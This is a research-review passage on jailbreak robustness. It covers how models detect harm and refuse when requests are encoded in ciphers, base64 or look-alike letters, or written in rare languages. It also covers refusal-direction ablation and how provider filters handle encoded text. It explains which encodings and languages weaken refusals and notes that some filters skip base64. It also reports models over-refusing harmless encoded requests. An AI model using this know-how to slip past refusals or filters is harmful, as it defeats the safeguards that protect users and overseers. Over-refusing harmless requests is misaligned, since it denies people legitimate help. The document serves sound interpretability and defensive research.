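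In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for the parts of a model that keep responding to harm when someone has altered the prompt to avoid a refusal. They studied attention heads, the parallel units in each attention component, which each draw on earlier tokens in a different pattern. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, some heads, mostly in the first few layers, became much less active on altered prompts, while others, mostly in layers 5 to 12, stayed active or became more active. Interfering with a few of the early heads stopped most refusals, whereas interfering with random heads had much less effect.

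These results may not carry over to ciphers. The altered prompts were not encoded, and the early heads became less active because of the wording around the request. The request's own words affected both groups of heads in much the same way. In a cipher, the heads cannot respond to those words until the model has decoded them. Yin and colleagues also measured activity along a refusal direction, so the activity that persisted might reflect a partial tendency to refuse rather than recognition of harm, which Zhao and colleagues distinguished from refusal.

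### Refusing encoded text whatever it asks

Mismatched generalization predicts that models will comply with encoded requests they should refuse. But a model can also go wrong by refusing every encoded request, harmful or not. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and added a sentence announcing that the request was encoded. In a separate condition, they kept the announcement but left the request in ordinary letters. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests each model refused, in that order.

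| Model | Plain text | Plain text with the announcement | Look-alike letters with the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly every request written in look-alike letters. Most of the increase in refusals came from telling the model that the requests were encoded, since it also refused 83% of harmless requests in ordinary letters when told this. Telling Qwen 2.5 7B the same thing had no effect, and only the letters changed its responses.

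All four models could decode the look-alike letters in 88% to 98% of cases, so comprehension failure doesn't explain these refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals no longer depended on the content of the requests, even though it could read them. Its many refusals of base64 in Maddula's test therefore look more like a reaction to the format, although Zhang and colleagues found that none of their models could read base64 well enough to repeat the comparison with it.

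The reaction varies by encoding. With bold mathematical letters, Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. The study's automated judge also counted replies as refusals if they merely repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. One annotator put 63% of the sampled refusals in that group, and another put 49%. Excluding replies that repeated the encoded text hardly changed the results for look-alike letters, but some of the remaining "refusals" were probably irrelevant replies.

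The same researchers tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each of three stages of training. Over the three stages, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in look-alike letters. The training helped about equally in both forms, which is better than mismatched generalization would suggest, but the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests much less well in look-alike letters. Look-alike letters are a mild change to the text, so the training might help less with base64.

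Zhang and colleagues used a probe to investigate why refusal stopped tracking harm, but withdrew that analysis. They say they can't tell whether the model loses the information about harm or just doesn't use it. Answering that requires tracing the information from the layers where it forms to the layers that produce a refusal.

### Gate and amplifier heads

In *How Alignment Routes*, Greg Frank traced the path from recognition to refusal in three small models: Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 2B. In an earlier study of four models, he had found that recognising a topic doesn't determine the response. Probes detected politically sensitive questions about China with at least 93.8% accuracy in every model, but Qwen2.5 7B answered such questions with propaganda 94% of the time, while GLM-4 9B answered accurately 88% of the time.

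Frank used pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". For Phi and Gemma, he paired harmful requests with harmless ones. He proposes, based on the results, that an early "gate" head responds to the detected content and triggers later "amplifier" heads, which strengthen the signal towards refusal. In Qwen, the detection signal forms in layers 15 and 16, and the likely gate is a head in layer 17. That head attends mainly to the sensitive words in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in control prompts. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position, so they probably depend on earlier components for information about the content.

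He identified the gates partly through activation interchange, a form of activation patching that works in both directions. The model first writes a short answer to the control prompt. The researcher then measures how unlikely the model finds that same answer after each prompt, as an average negative log-probability per token, ℓ. For a sensitive prompt *s*, a control prompt *c* and a head *h*:

necessity = ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*s*, with *h* taken from *c*)

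sufficiency = ℓ(*c*, with *h* taken from *s*) − ℓ(*c*)

Suppose ℓ is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the control, a gap of 2.0. If inserting the control version of one head lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 2.9, that head's necessity is 0.1, or 5% of the gap. If inserting the sensitive version raises ℓ from 1.0 to 1.06, its sufficiency is 0.06, or 3% of the gap. A head with both necessity and sufficiency is a candidate for the gate, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier.

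The effects were small. The gate's necessity and sufficiency were 1.13% and 0.34% of the gap in Qwen, 3.37% and 3.31% in Phi, and 8.45% and 1.34% in Gemma. The Qwen result is very unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 simulations with randomly flipped signs matched it. However, Frank ran the interchange on only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so the rest could include a stronger gate. The measure also doesn't isolate refusal. An answer about Berlin is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen partly because it is off topic, so a head that carries the topic would also score on this test.

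Removing the gate weakened the contribution of five of six later heads in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma, which is more direct evidence that later heads depend on it. But removing the gate alone barely changed what Phi wrote, and human raters judged that Phi still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests. Refusals fell sharply only when Frank intervened on groups of heads across several layers. The gate seems to be one of several routes from recognition to refusal.

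### The gate under a cipher

Frank then encoded the sensitive and harmful prompts with a random letter substitution, which he taught the models through examples in the prompt. He ran 120 prompts on each model, using political prompts for Qwen and harmful requests for Phi and Gemma. The detection signal in the table is a frozen-probe score.

| | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
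| Layer of the gate | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Layer where he measured the detection signal | 35 | 16 | 14 |
| Detection signal, plain text | 142.3 | 37.1 | 97.6 |
| Detection signal, cipher | 48.5 | 4.3 | 28.9 |
| Fall in the gate's necessity | 70% | about 99% | about 99% |
| Fall in the gate's sufficiency | 35% | about 86% | about 86% |

The detection signal fell by 66% in Qwen, 88% in Phi and 70% in Gemma. The gate's causal effect also fell, almost to zero in Phi and Gemma on the necessity measure. For this test, Frank measured the effect on the probe's direction instead of on the likelihood of an answer, so the sizes aren't comparable with the earlier percentages. According to automated labels, the models mostly decoded the encoded prompts or treated them as puzzles instead of refusing.

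The drop in the detection signal could be either a cause or a result of the gate's inactivity, because the layer in the table comes after the gate in all three models, and 18 layers after it in Qwen. At the gate's own layer, encoded prompts scored 5.1 in a pilot with eight prompts in Qwen, compared with 7.3 for plain harmless ones. Frank reports that encoded prompts generally scored like harmless ones at that stage.

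Harmless plain-language prompts also averaged 110.5 at layer 35 in Qwen, more than twice the score of the encoded sensitive ones. An encoded question about Tiananmen can't be less politically sensitive than a plain question about Berlin, so the encoding must have lowered the score for some other reason. As with frozen probes generally, the useful comparison is between sensitive and harmless prompts in the same cipher, but Frank compared encoded prompts only with plain ones.

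In Phi, the detection signal returned in layers 24 to 29, well after the gate in layer 13, and encoded harmful requests scored higher there than plain harmless ones. Qwen's scores also rose after the gate, but they rise with depth for harmless prompts too, so this is weak evidence of delayed recognition. The timing hypothesis is based on the possibility that Phi recognised the harm after its gate had run.

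Late decoding matters because a model computes its layers in order. A head in layer 13 can use only what the first 12 layers have produced, at its own position or at earlier ones. If a model works out what an encoded word means in layer 24, a gate head in layer 13 cannot use that meaning at any token of the prompt. A common English word needs no decoding, so its meaning is available almost from the start. The same model could therefore refuse the plain request but not the encoded one, even if it eventually recovered the same meaning from both.

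The contributions of individual heads in Phi partly fit this account. Under the cipher, the gate's direct contribution towards refusal fell from 0.74 to 0.16, while one head in layer 29 contributed as much as before. But the contribution of the strongest amplifier, in layer 16, fell only from 1.45 to 1.08. Removing the gate hadn't weakened this amplifier on plain text, so it must get much of its input from elsewhere. Phi still didn't refuse under the cipher, which suggests that this amplifier can't cause refusal without other heads.

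### Restoring the gate's signal

If the cipher prevents a refusal by depriving the gate of its usual input, restoring the gate's output might bring the refusal back. Frank tested this by inserting the gate's activation from the plain version of each request at the last token of the encoded prompt. In Phi, an automated check then labelled 58 of 120 responses as refusals, compared with none under the cipher alone. The rest of Phi's refusal mechanism evidently still worked on encoded prompts.

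This doesn't show that Phi had recognised anything in the cipher, because the inserted activation carried information from the plain version. A simpler explanation is that any foreign activation might have disrupted Phi and made it refuse. Inserting gate activations from harmless plain requests would test this. If those also produced dozens of refusals, information about harm wouldn't explain the effect. No human checked the 58 labels, and the automated check might have counted some confused replies as refusals.

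The same test produced no refusals in Qwen, even when Frank restored up to ten heads, including the gate. But Qwen had little refusal to restore. The automated check found only 9 refusals among the 120 plain political prompts, although two human raters counted 22 and 44. The test also changed only attention heads at the last token, while Qwen's MLPs carry part of the signal too. Frank therefore treats the result as neither confirming nor ruling out a similar mechanism in Qwen.

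### Too late, or never recovered

Frank leaves two explanations open for the later signal in Phi. The model may have recovered the meaning of the request, but only after the gate had run. Or it may never have recovered the meaning, and the signal may come from processing a cipher. A puzzle made of strange letter strings and worked examples differs from an ordinary harmless question in many ways, any of which could raise the score on a probe trained only on plain text.

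The second explanation is plausible for two reasons. First, Phi is a small model that had to learn a random alphabet from a few examples, and even the somewhat larger models that Fang and colleagues tested gained little from a consistent cipher. Second, automated checks found no refusals in Phi's 120 replies to encoded prompts, so it may seldom have decoded them correctly. If Phi had correctly written out a harmful request while decoding it, the plaintext would have passed through every layer again as familiar tokens, and the gate would have had another chance to respond. *HARC* (2026) describes this kind of recovery for three types of altered prompt, none of them a cipher. For one type, the signals for harmfulness and refusal were as weak as for harmless prompts while the model read the request, but partly returned while it wrote the reply. However, Phi could also have decoded a request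 and still not refused.

The easiest way to separate the two explanations would be to encode the harmless prompts as well. If Phi's score in layers 24 to 29 rose just as much for an encoded question about gardening, the rise would be a reaction to the cipher. A second control could use examples that teach one cipher alphabet and a request written in another. The prompt would look like the same kind of puzzle, but the examples would no longer help Phi decode it. If the score still rose, the rise couldn't depend on successful decoding.

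Activation patching could test the timing directly. A researcher could take Phi's activations for an encoded harmful request from a late layer, such as layer 27, and insert them before the gate in layer 13. If Phi then refused, but didn't refuse when the same was done with an encoded harmless request, the information about harm must have been present but too late for the gate. A negative result would be less informative, because early layers may not be able to use activations in the form late layers produce.

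Researchers could also test this by teaching Phi a cipher, as He and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B, and running a frozen probe at every layer. If the problem is that recognition comes too late, the signal should appear in earlier layers as the model gets better at the cipher, and refusals should return once it appears before the gate. If refusals didn't return even then, the fault would lie somewhere between recognition and refusal, as it does for some plain requests.

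The evidence for the timing hypothesis so far comes from one substitution cipher and a late signal in one 3.8-billion-parameter model, reported in a single-author preprint. Frank tried base64 only in the eight-prompt Qwen pilot, where it similarly weakened the detection signal. Base64 appears in pretraining data, so a larger model might decode it in earlier layers than a random alphabet introduced in the prompt. Nobody has yet measured whether that happens early enough for a gate to respond.

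## How translation differs from encoding

Like encoded requests, translated requests take a form that most of a model's safety training didn't use, yet models refuse many of them reliably. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. The model complied with 1.9% of them in English and 3.5% in German, but with 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language.

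ROT13 turns "water" into `jngre` by moving each letter 13 places through the alphabet, whereas the French translation, "eau", can't be predicted from the English word. Language models still process "eau" far more easily, because it appears in many French sentences in their training data and `jngre` rarely appears at all.

### How languages come to share concepts

The usual explanation for why language models share concepts across languages is that words with the same meaning appear in similar contexts. "Eau" tends to appear near the French words for drinking, rain and rivers, and "water" tends to appear near the English ones. A model has to learn both patterns to predict text well, and the patterns resemble each other because French and English speakers describe the same world. Attaching both sets of words to one concept of water takes less capacity than learning two separate concepts. Translated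 documents, bilingual dictionaries, names and numbers also link the two languages.

*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) describes a way to study generalisation between languages without the differences between real ones. The researchers create a "cloned language" by giving an existing language a second vocabulary, in which every symbol has an exact counterpart. The clone has the same syntax, meaning and statistics as the original. The researchers treat generalisation between clones as an upper limit for real languages with separate vocabularies, since no real pair matches so well.

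Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of natural languages and found that the models used very similar features across languages. Language-specific features mattered mostly in later layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how often each feature was active in 15 languages, and assigned a feature to one language if it was active less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 of about two million features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. However,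 they considered only features active on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language. A feature for water would be active much less often, so these results describe the model's general organisation rather than individual concepts.

### Is the shared space English?

Wendler and colleagues (2024) started a long dispute about whether this shared space is English. They applied the logit lens to models doing simple tasks in several languages. According to *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), the lens showed English words before words in the target language, whatever the input and output languages were. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) supported the view that the shared space is English. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes circuits that serve several languages but often use English as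 the default.

Models also write out their intermediate steps in English when they can. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that AI agents given tasks in other languages translate them into English, plan in English and then answer. Removing the translation tool made their decisions less consistent across languages, particularly for models that had relied on it heavily. Models told to reason in the language of the task did so less than 1% of the time. Written translation is a form of explicit decoding, so a model can read French implicitly or translate it in writing first, as it can with ROT13.

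But several findings suggest that English dominates inside models because it dominates their training data. Harrasse and colleagues found the same shared structure in models trained without any English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that English words appeared in the intermediate layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B during translation, but not in those of mGPT, a model trained on a balanced mix of languages. This comparison is only suggestive, because mGPT is also smaller, with 1.3 billion parameters, and differs from the other two models in other ways. Gurgurov and colleagues cite work in which models trained heavily on Japanese switched between English and Japanese internally, depending on the target language.

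*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) tested a model that takes in sound on 948 clips, with both the clips and the prompts in English. Among the lens's top words in the middle layers, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. For one music clip, the idea of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The researchers conclude that the model holds a concept that belongs to no language, and that the lens shows whichever token is nearest to it.

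The same explanation could account for much of the earlier evidence. A lens has to express every activation as a token. If the model has a language-neutral concept of water, and the closest token is "water" because English was so common in training, the lens will output the English word.

Even so, sharing a concept across languages apparently changes it a little. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and another language. The researchers aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. The concepts' positions differed more between bilingual and English-only models than among the English-only models.

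### Swapping "book" for "lemon"

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a model represents concepts separately from languages. They gave 200 pairs of translation prompts to Llama 2 7B. In one pair, the first prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For each pair, they copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

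| Layer of the copied activation | What the model tended to write |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The copied activation carried the output language from layer 12 onwards, but the concept only from about layer 17. Between those layers, copying the activation could change the language of the answer without changing the concept.

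This result left two possibilities. The model might have one concept of a book for all languages, or it might have a German-book concept that it converts directly into an Italian one. The researchers therefore took activations at the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and averaged them. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average over *k* languages is

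(1/*k*) Σ ( *z*<sub>book</sub> + *z*<sub>language *i*</sub> ) = *z*<sub>book</sub> + (1/*k*) Σ *z*<sub>language *i*</sub>

and the concept survives intact. If the two parts can't be separated, averaging should produce a muddle. In fact, the model translated the averaged concept into Chinese better than it translated a concept from a single language. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

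This is good evidence of interchangeability, the strongest sense in which two representations can be the same. The evidence covers only simple concepts in prompts that set up a word-translation task, and the researchers acknowledge that complex or culturally specific concepts may behave differently. They did not test a cipher, but the method would suit one. Researchers could add the activation for `obbx`, the ROT13 form of "book", to the average. If this helped as much as adding the activation for the Dutch word "boek", the model would have represented the cipher word with the same concept.

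Unlike encoding, translation also requires the model to choose a word order. "The green car" becomes "la voiture verte" in French, with the adjective after the noun. *Separating Syntax from Language* describes patching experiments on this choice. The researchers took a prompt for "green car" in French, where the answer should begin with "voiture", and inserted activations from a prompt for "red chair" in Dutch, which puts the adjective first. In Llama 3 8B, patching from layer 14 made the model write "verte", French for green. Patching from layer 17 produced "groene", Dutch for green, and from layer 19 "rode", Dutch for red. The model had therefore settled the word order first, then the language, then the concept.

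The same sequence appeared in eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the separate effect of word order was usually modest, and negligible in mGPT. ROT13 preserves the word order of an English sentence, so a model that recovers the words doesn't have to reorder them.

### One refusal direction for many languages

If languages share concepts, safety training in English should affect other languages too. Wang and colleagues tested this by translating harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. The table shows how often three models complied with the harmful prompts in five of the languages, before any intervention.

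| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

The researchers then calculated a refusal direction for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts:

*r* = mean( *h* , harmful prompts ) − mean( *h* , harmless prompts )

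Here *h* is the activation at one of the marker tokens after the user's message, in the layer where removing the direction had the largest effect on refusals. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, raising compliance to nearly 90% or more in every language where the model had previously refused. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance rate in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

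These results show that models decline requests in much the same way in many languages, but they are weaker evidence about whether models recognise harm equally well in each. The researchers excluded harmful prompts that the model leaned towards answering, so they derived each direction only from requests it already tended to refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal applies here.

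They attributed the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each activation is to its own group and to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and one near 0 means they overlap. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. However, it scored 0.32 in Yoruba, where it complied far more often than in German, so separation as measured by this score can't be the whole explanation.

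### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with three languages that have much less text available for training: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, a close relative of Farsi written in Cyrillic. Ivanova calculated a refusal direction from each of these languages and from English, using one model, Qwen2.5 14B.

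The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with. The first row is the normal model, and the other rows are the model after Ivanova removed a direction taken from the language on the left.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
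| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The model complied with so many Bashkir and Tajik requests from the start that its rate had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the available room each intervention used, where *c* is the compliance rate:

Δ = ( *c*<sub>after</sub> − *c*<sub>before</sub> ) / ( 1 − *c*<sub>before</sub> )

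By this measure, the English direction had a large effect everywhere, about 0.8 in Bashkir and 0.9 in Tajik. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model comply with fewer Bashkir requests (Δ = −1.30).

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That seems right for Bashkir and Tajik requests, but too strong for requests in other languages. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the largest possible increase. In English, it produced 30% of the largest possible increase. So the Tajik direction must partly overlap with whatever controls refusal in those languages. It may have had no effect in Tajik because the model already refused very few Tajik requests.

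Adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. The later steps towards refusal therefore still partly worked in Bashkir and Tajik, but the unfamiliar text didn't trigger them. Frank saw the same pattern in Phi-4-mini after restoring the gate's signal.

These languages give only mixed support to the timing hypothesis for ciphers. Ivanova took her directions from layer 30, where the English one worked best. The Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at that layer, but the two were more closely aligned at around layers 35 to 40. This would fit a model that recognises harmful Bashkir requests too late. But the Tajik direction aligned most closely with the English one at around layers 20 to 25, before layer 30, so late recognition can't explain both results.

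Ivanova also counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance. This included cases where the model misread a Bashkir request and wrote about something else, which Maddula would have labelled a comprehension failure. Ivanova machine-translated the requests and checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so she is least confident about the Bashkir. Some of the 87.9% may therefore reflect bad translations or poor comprehension rather than actual compliance.

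### The same language in another script

A change of script resembles a simple cipher, because it replaces the letters and keeps the words. The Serbian word for "water" is "voda" in the Latin alphabet and "вода" in Cyrillic, and Serbian readers use both. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares features for 30 sentences written in both scripts, using five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The tokenizer produces completely different tokens for the two scripts.

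Karne listed the active features at the last token of each sentence and computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists, *A* and *B*:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The similarity between two sentences is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. If two sentences each had 60 active features and shared 44, their similarity would be 44/76, or 0.58.

| Pair of sentences | Mean similarity |
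|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script made slightly less difference than rephrasing the sentence. Larger models were better at separating meaning from form. In the 27-billion-parameter model, similarity was 0.65 for the same sentence in both scripts and about 0.21 for unrelated sentences, compared with 0.50 and 0.42 in the smallest model. Karne did not change any of the features, so the study can't show whether the shared features affect what the model does.

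Both scripts are common in everyday use, so a model can learn "voda" and "вода" as two ordinary words without applying the near-perfect letter mapping between the scripts. The similarity therefore doesn't establish that models can recognize the meaning of text in a substitution cipher. Testing the same 30 sentences in an invented alphabet would show how much the similarity depends on familiarity with the script. If it fell from 0.58 to near 0.28, that would mean a regular letter mapping contributes very little by itself.

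The Tajik results suggest it might fall. Tajik and Farsi speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic and has far less text online. Ivanova did not test Farsi. If Qwen2.5 14B reliably refused harmful requests in Farsi, its 92% compliance with them in Tajik would suggest that a close relative in another script doesn't help much when the model has seen little text in the script being tested.

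Models seem to use Latin letters as an intermediate form when they write in other scripts, much as they pivot through English words. When Gurgurov and colleagues had Llama 2 13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the Latin-letter pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters.

A few attention heads in late layers controlled which script the model wrote in. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the activations of five heads with those from the same prompts in Devanagari. When they did this at every token of the answer, the model switched to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Replacing only two or three of the heads, or five chosen at random, had almost no effect. These heads control how the model writes, so this result shows little about how it reads an unfamiliar script.

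A steering vector for switching from Latin to non-Latin letters, based on Hindi and Arabic, was not specific to one script. It sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The ROT13 vector that made Llama 3.1 8B write in Swahili and Welsh may have been similarly unspecific.

### A natural language inside a cipher

*Rashid* combined translation and encoding. The researchers took ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and replaced each letter with another from the same alphabet, swapping vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants. They gave each result an invented name, such as "Gerestal", and presented it to GPT-5.1 as a new language. Enciphered French keeps French grammar, word order and word frequencies. But to connect the enciphered "eau" with water, the model would need to undo the cipher or learn it as a new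 word.

The preserved structure alone was almost no help. When GPT-5.1 received only the enciphered text, its translations were unrelated to the originals. The researchers then added dictionary entries, three example translations, grammatical labels for each word and a short description of the grammar. Translations into English improved, but an automated check that lists errors still gave 88.1% of them the worst possible score. The figure was 99% for translations from English into the enciphered languages.

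Supplying a meaning for nearly every word, including inflected forms, made a larger difference. Translations into English generally improved, and those from enciphered German gained more than 10 points on a measure of meaning. In one German example, though, an imperfect dictionary match still led the model to write "paranoid relationships" instead of "parasocial relationships". In a French one, it mistook "firm", meaning a company, for a farm. Errors like these come from choosing between words, which decoding a letter cipher with a known key doesn't require.

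Explicit decoding also helped GPT-5.1, which did best on multiple-choice questions in the enciphered languages when it translated each question into English before answering. It had the same dictionaries and examples when it answered directly, so the benefit must have come from working with English text.

### Translation and encoding compared

The table summarises the differences for a model reading the text. Script changes and enciphered languages fall between translation and the common encodings, and show which differences matter most.

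| | Translation | Change of script | Enciphered natural language | Morse, base64 or ROT13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mapping | Use of words in large amounts of text | Mostly use, although letter rules exist | An invented letter rule that the model isn't given | A public rule, with fewer examples in use |
| Token familiarity | High in common languages, low in rare ones | High if both scripts are common | Low | Low |
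| Word order | Often changes | Stays the same | Follows the hidden language, so may differ from English | Stays the same |
| Ambiguity | Words and idioms can have several translations | Small, if the letter mapping is regular | Same as translation, once deciphered | Almost none, apart from lost capitals and gaps in Morse |
| Explicit decoding | Usually unnecessary in common languages | Usually unnecessary if both scripts are common | Helps, but the model needs a dictionary | Often needed for rare ciphers, less often for common encodings |
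| Typical failure | Weaker refusals in rare languages | Less feature overlap in small models | Missing words and wrong word senses | Unrelated answers, or refusals of harmless text |

Models handle common languages better than encodings, even though encoding avoids the changes in word order and the ambiguity that complicate translation. A regular mapping matters less than whether the model has seen the tokens used often enough to connect them with concepts. Serbian's two scripts have a regular letter mapping and plenty of training text, and the model's features for them overlap well. GPT-5.1 couldn't read enciphered French, which has a regular mapping but no training text.

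### Where the comparison with rare languages holds

Training covers both rare languages and ciphers thinly. Mismatched generalization therefore predicts weak refusals in either case, provided the model can read the text. This rarity may also be why Gross and colleagues found ciphers close to less common languages in Llama models. For both, the evidence suggests that a model can still be able to refuse but fail to recognise when it should.

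The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well a model handles it. Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, yet Qwen2.5 14B complied with 61.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 24.7% in Belarusian. Belarusian has more text and tools available to researchers, and it resembles Russian. A rare language can benefit from being related to a better-known one. Some ciphers are related too, such as those that shift the alphabet by different amounts, but GPT-4's skill with the common shifts didn't carry over to the rare ones.

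Translation and encoding differ in what the model has to learn. ROT13 keeps the grammar of English and adds no vocabulary, so a model that has mastered 26 letter substitutions can read any English sentence in it, including sentences about subjects that nobody has ever discussed in ROT13. This probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B could learn five ciphers well enough for a harm probe trained on plain text to work on all of them. Bashkir, by contrast, has thousands of words and its own grammar and idioms, and no rule derives them from English.

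Developers can generate unlimited encoded examples for safety training from English text, with no translation errors. For Bashkir, they depend on translators and on machine translation, which is weakest for languages like it. Refusing all requests in an unfamiliar form would also harm Bashkir speakers more than base64 users, because most people who send a harmless question in base64 could send it in plain text, but someone who speaks mainly Bashkir may have no good alternative.

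However, the difference between a cipher and a language depends partly on the training data and the tokenizer. A cloned language is effectively a cipher that replaces whole tokens and comes with a large body of text. If the web contained as much ROT13 as French, and tokenizers kept common ROT13 words whole, a model could learn `jngre` from the words around it, just as it learns "eau". Base64 would still be harder because it has several spellings for each word.

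## How providers' filters respond to encoded text

Providers of commercial chatbots usually run filters around the model. These filters can stop an encoded message before the model processes it, while the model is processing it, or after the model has written a reply. A blocked base64 request may therefore be evidence about the model or only about a filter.

Filters can be form-based, reacting to features such as a long run of letters and digits without spaces, or content-based, reacting to what the text means however it is written. Many probably combine the two, but providers rarely publish enough detail to show how much their filters rely on each.

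### The route of a message

Suppose a user sends `V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGaW5sYW5kPw==`, the base64 for "What is the capital of Finland?". An input filter receives these 44 characters. If it lets them through, the model turns them into tokens and then activations, which a probe can score. The model then answers "Helsinki", and an output filter receives that word, either alone or with the request.

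| Component | What it receives | Can it react to form? | Can it react to content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | The characters of the message | Yes | Only for strings that somebody has listed |
| Text classifier on the input | The text of the message | Yes, if its training taught it to | Only if it can read the encoding |
| Decoder followed by a classifier | The message with its encoded parts decoded | Yes | Yes, for the encodings the decoder covers |
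| The model | The message as tokens | Yes, by refusing whatever looks encoded | Yes, if it recovers the meaning in time |
| Activation probe | The model's activations | Yes | Yes, if the model has recovered the meaning and the probe responds to it |
| Output classifier | The reply | Yes, if the reply is encoded | Yes, if it can read the reply |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the reply together | Yes | Yes, if it can read enough of the two |

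### Rules and classifiers on the input

A pattern rule is the kind of filter that takes the least compute. A rule for base64 could match a long unbroken run of characters from the 64-character table, and one for Morse could match groups of dots and dashes. ROT13 is harder to recognise this way because it uses ordinary letters and spacing, though its letter frequencies are unusual, with r about as common as e is in English.

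Pattern rules can also search for particular words in encoded form. YARA-X, for example, searches for the three forms a word can take in base64. But these rules match a word regardless of context, so a rule for "water" matches both an encoded recipe and an encoded flood warning.

A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score a whole message. Google Cloud sells such classifiers in Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and replies for risks including hate speech, dangerous content and attempts to override a model's instructions. The *Model Armor overview* states that the service doesn't decode or inspect content in base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or ciphertext.

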